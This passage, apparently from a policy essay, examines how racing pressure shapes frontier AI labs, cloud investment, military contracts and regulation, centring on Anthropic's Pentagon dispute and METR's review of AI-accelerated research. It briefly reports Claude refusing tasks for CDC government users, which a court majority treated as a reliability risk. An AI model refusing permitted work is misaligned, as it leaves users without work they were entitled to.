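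The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public because it was so much better at hacking than its predecessors. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The danger Anthropic cited was therefore at least partly real.

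Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months. It gave defenders a head start and cost Anthropic sales, so it is good evidence that a leading laboratory can hold back a valuable product. But even the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so the decision depended on the judgement of Anthropic's managers at the time, who could have decided otherwise without breaching a published threshold.

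In all three delays, the laboratory held back a release. It could keep using the model and working on the next one, so it gave up revenue and publicity but little of its technical position. A laboratory that paused development would give up much more, and the difference grows as the models become useful for AI research.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. It received confidential data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no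 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This estimate was partly based on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. Researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants.

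In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and even if programmers work 12 times as fast, the company as a whole does not, because experiments still take time and computing power. The benchmark index also has weaknesses. It covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

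Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals need to see each other's conduct before they can stop together. If McCandlish is right, publishing the details that would reveal a laboratory's conduct could also help its rivals accelerate.

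The faster research moves, the further a laboratory falls behind when it pauses. If it stopped for three months while its rivals continued at the old pace, it would fall three months behind. If its rivals were moving twice as fast, it would fall behind by what used to be six months of progress. It would fall further still if the rivals used each new model to build the next one sooner.

RAND's game shows how this can change the decision. With the prize A at 100, mutual caution was stable because the gain from racing, 16, was less than the shared loss of 20. If self-accelerating research cut a cautious country's chance of beating a fast one from 30 to 20 percent, the gain would rise to 0.3 × 80 = 24. Racing would then be the better choice even against a cautious rival, although the prize and the danger would be the same. METR studied only one company, so its findings cannot show how large this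 effect is in the real race.

AI can also speed up safety research, so three months spent only on safety might now achieve more than they once did. A laboratory could stop training a stronger model and use its best current one for safety research. That would make a pause more valuable for everyone, but the laboratory could still fall behind if its rivals kept going.

Anthropic had already defined a danger threshold for this kind of acceleration. Under its July 2026 policy, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, and if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and likely to bring even greater acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had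 already crossed the threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, as KSL noted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down.

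Anthropic does not have to pause just because a model meets the threshold. Its policy does require an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on such a model. Anthropic has also promised ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It would have to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point. That would be hard to show, because OpenAI has reported strong progress towards its own AI researcher.

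## Companies as investors and military suppliers

Computing power limits how fast a laboratory can train models, and a few much larger companies own most of it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build the biggest data centres. All four run their own AI on them, and all except Meta also rent out capacity to laboratories and other customers, a business called cloud computing. The companies have to order chips, buildings and electricity long before they know how much AI customers will pay for.

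### Why a company might overbuild on purpose

A company that builds too little has to turn customers away, and one that builds too much pays for chips that sit idle. Suppose each missing unit of capacity costs it U and each idle unit costs it O. It should keep building until the chance of having enough reaches

U / (U + O).

Economists call this the newsvendor model, after a street seller who decides each morning how many newspapers to buy. If a missing unit costs the company as much as an idle one, it should accept an even chance of running short. If a missing unit costs four times as much, it should aim for an 80 percent chance of having enough, so it will usually have capacity to spare.

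U is the commercial version of L, the loss from lacking a technology when a rival has it. Fear of exclusion makes U large. In an ordinary shortage, a company loses a sale, but customers who build their software around a rival's AI may stay with that rival for years. Google could also lose existing business if people move from search engines to chatbots.

Executives have described their choice in much the same way. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said it would be "very unfortunate" to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that building too slowly was a higher risk. Both men were defending large budgets, so they had a reason to stress the danger of spending too little.

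They may also think that O is small. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that if Meta built too much, it could pause building until it needed the extra capacity. That plan is reasonable for buildings and power lines, which last for decades, but it works less well for AI chips because better ones appear within a few years.

The newsvendor model describes one company at a time, but several companies may be preparing for the same customer. Suppose four companies compete for a customer who needs 100 units of capacity, and each has a one-in-four chance of winning. If a missing unit still costs four times as much as an idle one, each company should build all 100 units. Three hundred units will then go unused, even though each company made the best choice given its own odds and costs.

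### Spending in 2026

The four companies spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table shows their plans for all of 2026, in billions of dollars, as of three different months. The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
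| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

These totals include some things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Fear of exclusion explains only part of the spending. Customers are also asking for more than the companies can supply. According to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026), Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in April that the company had underestimated how much computing power it needed. By then, Google's cloud business had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of work it had not yet delivered. Microsoft lowered its October figure because outside suppliers were late providing capacity, not because it wanted less.

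However, some of this demand is fragile. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that about 45 percent of its $625 billion in undelivered cloud contracts came from OpenAI, which was losing money and relied on investors to pay its bills. If investors stopped funding the laboratories, data centres that look fully booked could turn out to be surplus.

### How investors responded

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta raised their spending plans on the same day in April 2026. Alphabet's shares rose more than 6 percent and Meta's fell about 10 percent. City AM's *Big Tech results* attributed the difference to Google's cloud revenue, which had grown 63 percent in a year, whereas Meta had no cloud business to recoup its spending. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* quoted Zuckerberg telling analysts that Meta did not have "a very precise plan"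 for developing each of its AI products.

By the autumn, fast cloud growth no longer protected Alphabet's share price. Its shares lost more than 12 percent in the first trading session after its October results, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Amazon's and Meta's shares fell less, and Microsoft's barely moved. Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled in a year, and it had not raised its spending plan. But its profit had fallen 25 percent, its total revenue was below forecasts, and it had only $9 billion of cash left after investment, the Israeli news site Ynet reported. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, about $5 billion less than analysts expected.

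Investors therefore don't reward spending for its own sake, and they seem to have become less patient. The October figures can't show how much of the fall in Alphabet's share price came from its spending, because disappointing profits also lower share prices.

Meta's conduct is better evidence on whether falling shares make a company spend less. Investors drove down its shares in April over its plan to spend at least $125 billion, but it raised that minimum to $130 billion by July and $135 billion in October. Meta is an extreme case because Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes, so unhappy shareholders can sell but cannot overrule him. The other three companies have no such owner, but they published their October plans before their shares reacted, so those plans don't show how they respond to pressure from investors.

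Lenders may have more influence than shareholders, because a company that borrows has to keep persuading them, while one that invests its own profits can ignore sceptics. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. LaC News24 also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in. The build-out could therefore slow if lenders lost confidence, even if nobody involved had become more worried about safety.

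### The pull of a share offering

Laboratories have no established, profitable business to pay for their computing power, so they depend more on outside money. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares sold for $83 and closed at $97.17 that day, but by the next morning they had briefly fallen to within 50 cents of the offer price. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for an offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion.

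A laboratory that expects to go public has reasons to show fast growth and settle disputes with large customers. Once it is public, it has to publish results every quarter, and its employees can watch the value of their shares each day. If it held back a model for three months of testing, investors would see the lost revenue in its next report and could compare its results with a rival's.

A listing can also make caution easier. A laboratory with $81 billion depends less on any one customer or backer. A listed company also has to tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for dangerous acceleration. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can legally weigh its mission against its shareholders' profits, which protects directors who choose to pause but does not require a pause. Anthropic listed too recently for anyone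 to know which of these effects will be stronger.

### From Project Maven to classified networks

Armed forces are demanding customers but not especially large ones for companies of this size. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 600 times the maximum value of Google's agreement. Direct sales therefore only weakly explain why the companies have become more willing to do military work, though larger contracts could follow.

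In 2018 Google was still willing to turn down military work. It decided that year not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees had signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and some had resigned. Google's new AI principles ruled out surveillance that violated international norms, as well as weapons. That October it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles.

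After Google withdrew from Project Maven and from the competition for the Pentagon's cloud contract, the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and Microsoft and Amazon kept competing for the contract. Google's withdrawals kept its own products out of Maven but had little effect on what the military could do.

The companies then relaxed their rules within about a year of each other:

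| Date | Company | Change | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Replaced a ban on "military and warfare" uses with a narrower one on harming people or developing weapons | To make its rules clearer and allow national security work such as cyber defence |
| November 2024 | Meta | Allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models | To support American and allied security and help American open models outcompete Chinese ones |
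| December 2024 | OpenAI | Joined the weapons maker Anduril in developing defences against drones | To protect American forces and support democratic values |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance | Global competition for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win |

In 2018 Google explained its decision by saying what AI should not do, but by 2025 it was talking mainly about which countries should lead in AI. The new explanation was also convenient, because each company wanted the government's goodwill on regulation and trade.

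Meta had a more specific reason to change its policy. Anyone could download its Llama models, and a few days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted one for military use. Meta said the researchers had broken its rules, but it could not take the model back, so its ban on military use restricted only the armed forces that respected it.

Laboratories then began supplying models for classified networks, which carry the military's most sensitive work. Anthropic was the first frontier laboratory to do so, and xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed to follow in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to calm the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and thought the terms were good. Google said it was proud to join other companies in supporting national security.

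### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set the terms for these agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that department head Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memorandum describes military AI as a race and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

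Hegseth therefore told officials to get the latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. The officials had to report monthly on how quickly they were deploying AI. A new "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement that Congress had not written into law, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to allow "any lawful use".

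In terms of the earlier inequality, Hegseth decided that L was larger than the danger that haste adds to C. He gave no estimate of either. His conclusion is easy to accept for software that drafts supply reports, where people can correct a mistake with little effort, but much harder to accept for choosing targets. The memorandum applies the same rule to both, since its seven leading projects include office software and AI agents that would assist with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

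Two other parts of the memorandum affect companies' bargaining power. It counts private investment of hundreds of billions of dollars as a military advantage, so a company that builds data centres for commercial reasons also adds to what the Pentagon can draw on. It also directs officials to design systems so that they can replace any component quickly. A company can achieve less by setting conditions when its model is easier to replace with another company's.

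### Anthropic's two limits

By then the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic over such terms. The most detailed account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which reviews the emails and official records. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks and had praised its work. In the autumn of 2025, it told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and allow every lawful use.

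Anthropic agreed to drop most of its prohibitions. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, so his objection to autonomous weapons could disappear as the technology improved. He objected to surveillance because Congress had not written the law with AI in mind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

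The Pentagon replied that it planned neither use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. The dispute was mainly about who would decide unclear cases. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could say that a lawful operation broke the contract, and commanders might not learn of the objection until they needed the model.

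The best case for the Pentagon's position is Thayer's (2026) *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. But governments routinely accept conditions from suppliers, and a buyer that rejects them can usually buy elsewhere.

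Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many of his other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for dangers to national security that the government normally reserves for companies with links to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to provide Claude without limits.

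Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws on 3 March. The following day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that they were "very close".

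### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but found that it had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism. The relevant law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she did not think Anthropic fitted that description.

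Lin relied on the facts that Anthropic cannot see or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. By the time of the ruling, it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

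However, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting, applied a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it in ways that disrupt its use.

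Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A model that refuses an order at a critical moment would endanger an operation equally whether its maker intended sabotage or had sincere ethical concerns.

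The majority pointed to two incidents. Claude had refused tasks for government users, and Anthropic had questioned whether its contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin's order makes both look less serious. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The question about the operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive, who raised it with a software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The majority's concern about reliability still has some basis, because even careful tests cannot cover every situation in which a model might refuse.

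The courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive, although he had made both designations on the same day. Lin thought he wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found that he had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. Henderson thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

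On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same judges or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision. In the meantime, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but the wider bans that Lin had struck down were no longer in force.

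### What the refusal achieved

A company's refusal to supply a product prevents a use only if nobody else will supply it. Suppose the company has three rivals, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing to the buyer's terms. The chance that all three refuse is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. The company's refusal would then avoid its own involvement but probably not change what the buyer can do.

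Anthropic's rivals were willing to supply the Pentagon. xAI had agreed to supply classified systems before the deadline, and OpenAI announced its agreement hours after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Having other suppliers made it easier for Hegseth to punish Anthropic, since he would not have to do without advanced AI for long.

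Replacing Claude still took time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In September, more than six months after the blacklisting, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the transfer of classified work was nearly complete. Anthropic had promised continuity during the transition, so it did not use the delay to seek better terms.

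Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect on the terms its rivals obtained. OpenAI said its contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. It repeated these limits in a July statement described in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound at least as strict as those for which the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic.

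The Pentagon could accept the limits in OpenAI's and Google's contracts because their wording did not give either company the final decision. The contract text that OpenAI published in February allowed use for all lawful purposes. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, which mostly restated existing rules. The Information reported in April that Google's contract was similar. Under its terms, the military should not use the AI for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations.

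In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater". Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the agreement, and within days the company added stronger wording on the surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal had drawn public attention to both issues, which probably made it harder for rivals to sign without any limits. But Altman had told his staff before the blacklisting that he shared Anthropic's concerns, so OpenAI might have asked for some limits anyway.

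A joint refusal would have been much stronger, because if all four laboratories had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court brief they filed in their personal capacities, but their employers still supplied the Pentagon. In 2018, by contrast, Google's management had given in to its staff.

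### The price of refusing

A company that rejects a customer's terms ordinarily loses only that sale. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told Lin's court that the full set of government measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times as much. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-defence work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

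The estimate comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing the court a large loss, and Lin suspended the measures within a month. Still, Anthropic could afford to refuse. Most of its income came from businesses with no connection to the Pentagon, and it raised a record sum in November while the remaining designation was still in force. The day after the company's debut, Michael told CNBC that it was "definitely" a supply chain risk. A smaller firm that depended on defence contracts could not have survived the same treatment so easily.

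The government also kept working with Anthropic where it needed to. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, officials discussed how agencies could use Claude Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the White House included Anthropic in a December meeting of companies that had signed its AI accord. A laboratory whose model nobody else can match is partly protected from punishment, which gives even a cautious company another reason to stay at the frontier.

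Structural pressure explains only part of this dispute. Almost any defence department would want the best AI with as few conditions as possible, particularly if it believed that its rivals faced none. But the US department could have got this by choosing another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do. Trump and Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from unrelated customers, which other officials might not have done.

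The appeals court's ruling could still affect companies that have never had a dispute with the Pentagon. Every leading laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. If such training counts as manipulation whatever its purpose, the law could cover all of them, and whether it was used against a particular company would depend largely on the Secretary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned that the government might now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A company that wanted military customers would have reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or to ask for the Pentagon's approval before adding any.

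## Governments as sponsors and regulators of the same industry

The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer. Other parts of the government set the legal requirements for AI companies, and they want those companies to succeed for much the same reasons the Pentagon wants their models. A government that believes AI determines national strength has a stake in the success of the industry it is supposed to restrain.

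A simple comparison shows how this affects regulation. Let H be the harm from accidents and crime that a rule would prevent, G the rule's cost in lost growth, and S the ground that the country would lose to a rival without the same rule. The government gains from adopting the rule when

H > G + S.

Suppose H is 6 and G is 4. With no rival, the rule is worth having. If it slows the country's own developers and S is 5, the rule is no longer worth having. S grows with the technology's strategic importance, so rules of this kind become harder to justify. But some rules mainly keep rivals from getting a technology. These improve the country's position against its rivals, so S is negative. If S is −5, the government gains from such a rule even if H is zero because the rule prevents no accidents or crimes.

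### What governments stand to lose

AI companies and their suppliers bring in tax revenue. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that the technology industry was still driving American growth even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks. President Trump warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", his term for both AI and data centres. The gains may be smaller than he expects. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's conservative estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.5 percent over ten years.

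A government that depends on the industry can still regulate it. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and relies heavily on taxing its residents' incomes and investment gains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, but a year later he signed a milder one that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Commercial interests can also weaken export controls aimed at a rival country. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and Trump said the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The approved buyers included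 Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so revenue may not have been the only motive.

Chatham House found that many countries without frontier laboratories had become less willing to regulate American or Chinese technology strictly because they feared losing access to it. Other countries protect the few developers they have. France and Germany, which each had a promising start-up at the time, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the large models on which other AI products depend.

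Armed forces also need the companies, and a military that relies on commercial models has little reason to welcome civilian rules that would delay them. The Pentagon's January memorandum listed testing among the possible barriers to adopting AI. At an investors' event in San Francisco in October, a speaker said that $13.5 billion of a $1 trillion American defence budget would go to autonomous systems and AI. The Associated Press reported that founders and investors there expected light regulation to raise the profits of companies selling defence and security systems.

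Voters may push in the other direction. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. However, the poll did not measure which AI rules voters wanted.

### The American campaign against AI rules

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave AI's importance as a reason to regulate it lightly, calling it "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" at such an early stage. It told agencies to look for rules that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send some federal money. On the same day, Trump signed an order to help companies sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad. The order, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320*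 (2025), presents these exports as a way to secure American "technological dominance".

The plan also asked the government to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI. The legal site Just Security noted that some safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations.

Either competition with China or a general dislike of regulation could explain the plan's hostility to regulation. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for every new one, across all industries, including those without a Chinese competitor. He had also campaigned on repealing President Biden's order on AI, and he repealed it on his first day back in office. Rivalry with China was compatible with stricter rules than Trump's. Biden faced the same rival and also wanted the United States to lead, but his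 order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", to discourage burdensome state AI laws so that the country "wins the AI race", according to the law firm DWT (2025). The order made the Attorney General responsible for suing states over such laws. It also included a plan to withhold federal money from states that passed them, similar to one Congress had declined to enact that summer, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump also told his advisers to prepare a federal law that would override them.

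The order gives three reasons besides the race. Companies would have to follow up to 50 different sets of rules, which would be an administrative burden even without a foreign rival. Trump also objected that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some were regulating businesses beyond their borders. The race makes the administrative burden seem more urgent, but a single federal law would have removed it whether the law was strict or lenient. Trump's preference for leniency therefore needs another explanation, such as ideology or the industry's influence.

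The appeal to competition did not persuade all Republicans. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, reported that the December order was delayed after opposition in Congress, including from Republicans. The final version added limits on the proposed federal law, which would, for example, leave state child safety laws in place.

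### Delay in Brussels and a new name in London

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" uses of AI. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its official title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), describes its purpose as "the simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence". The final text set these dates:

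| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU was not backing down but needed standards and guidelines ready before the duties took effect, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reported that industry and member states also doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reported that the delay was also meant to make Europe more competitive, and quoted the lawyer Joerg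 Heidrich, who thought the original deadline had been practically impossible to meet.

The administrative explanation is convincing. Companies were supposed to show that they complied by following technical standards, which Europe's standards bodies had not finished writing. Competition to build better models does not seem to have been the main cause, because a government focused mainly on it would have first eased the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and the new regulation rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The regulation also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) noted, and banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

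Competition still had some influence. TRT World cited reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and that Washington had raised concerns. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the Act overregulated AI and argued that the EU had only gained time, despite its talk of competitiveness. If she is right, companies will face much the same burden at a later date.

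In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance had criticised excessive regulation. The timing fits Chatham House's view that the British government wanted American investment and a business environment closer to America's.

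The institute's work changed less than its name suggests. It had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it also helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before the model's release in 2026. The government's failure to legislate is better evidence of a retreat. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but Chatham House found that the government had put investment first.

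### The turn to control in June 2026

American policy changed after Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. The White House prepared an order on frontier models in May but abruptly postponed it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days for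 this review.

Officials soon went further than the order:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
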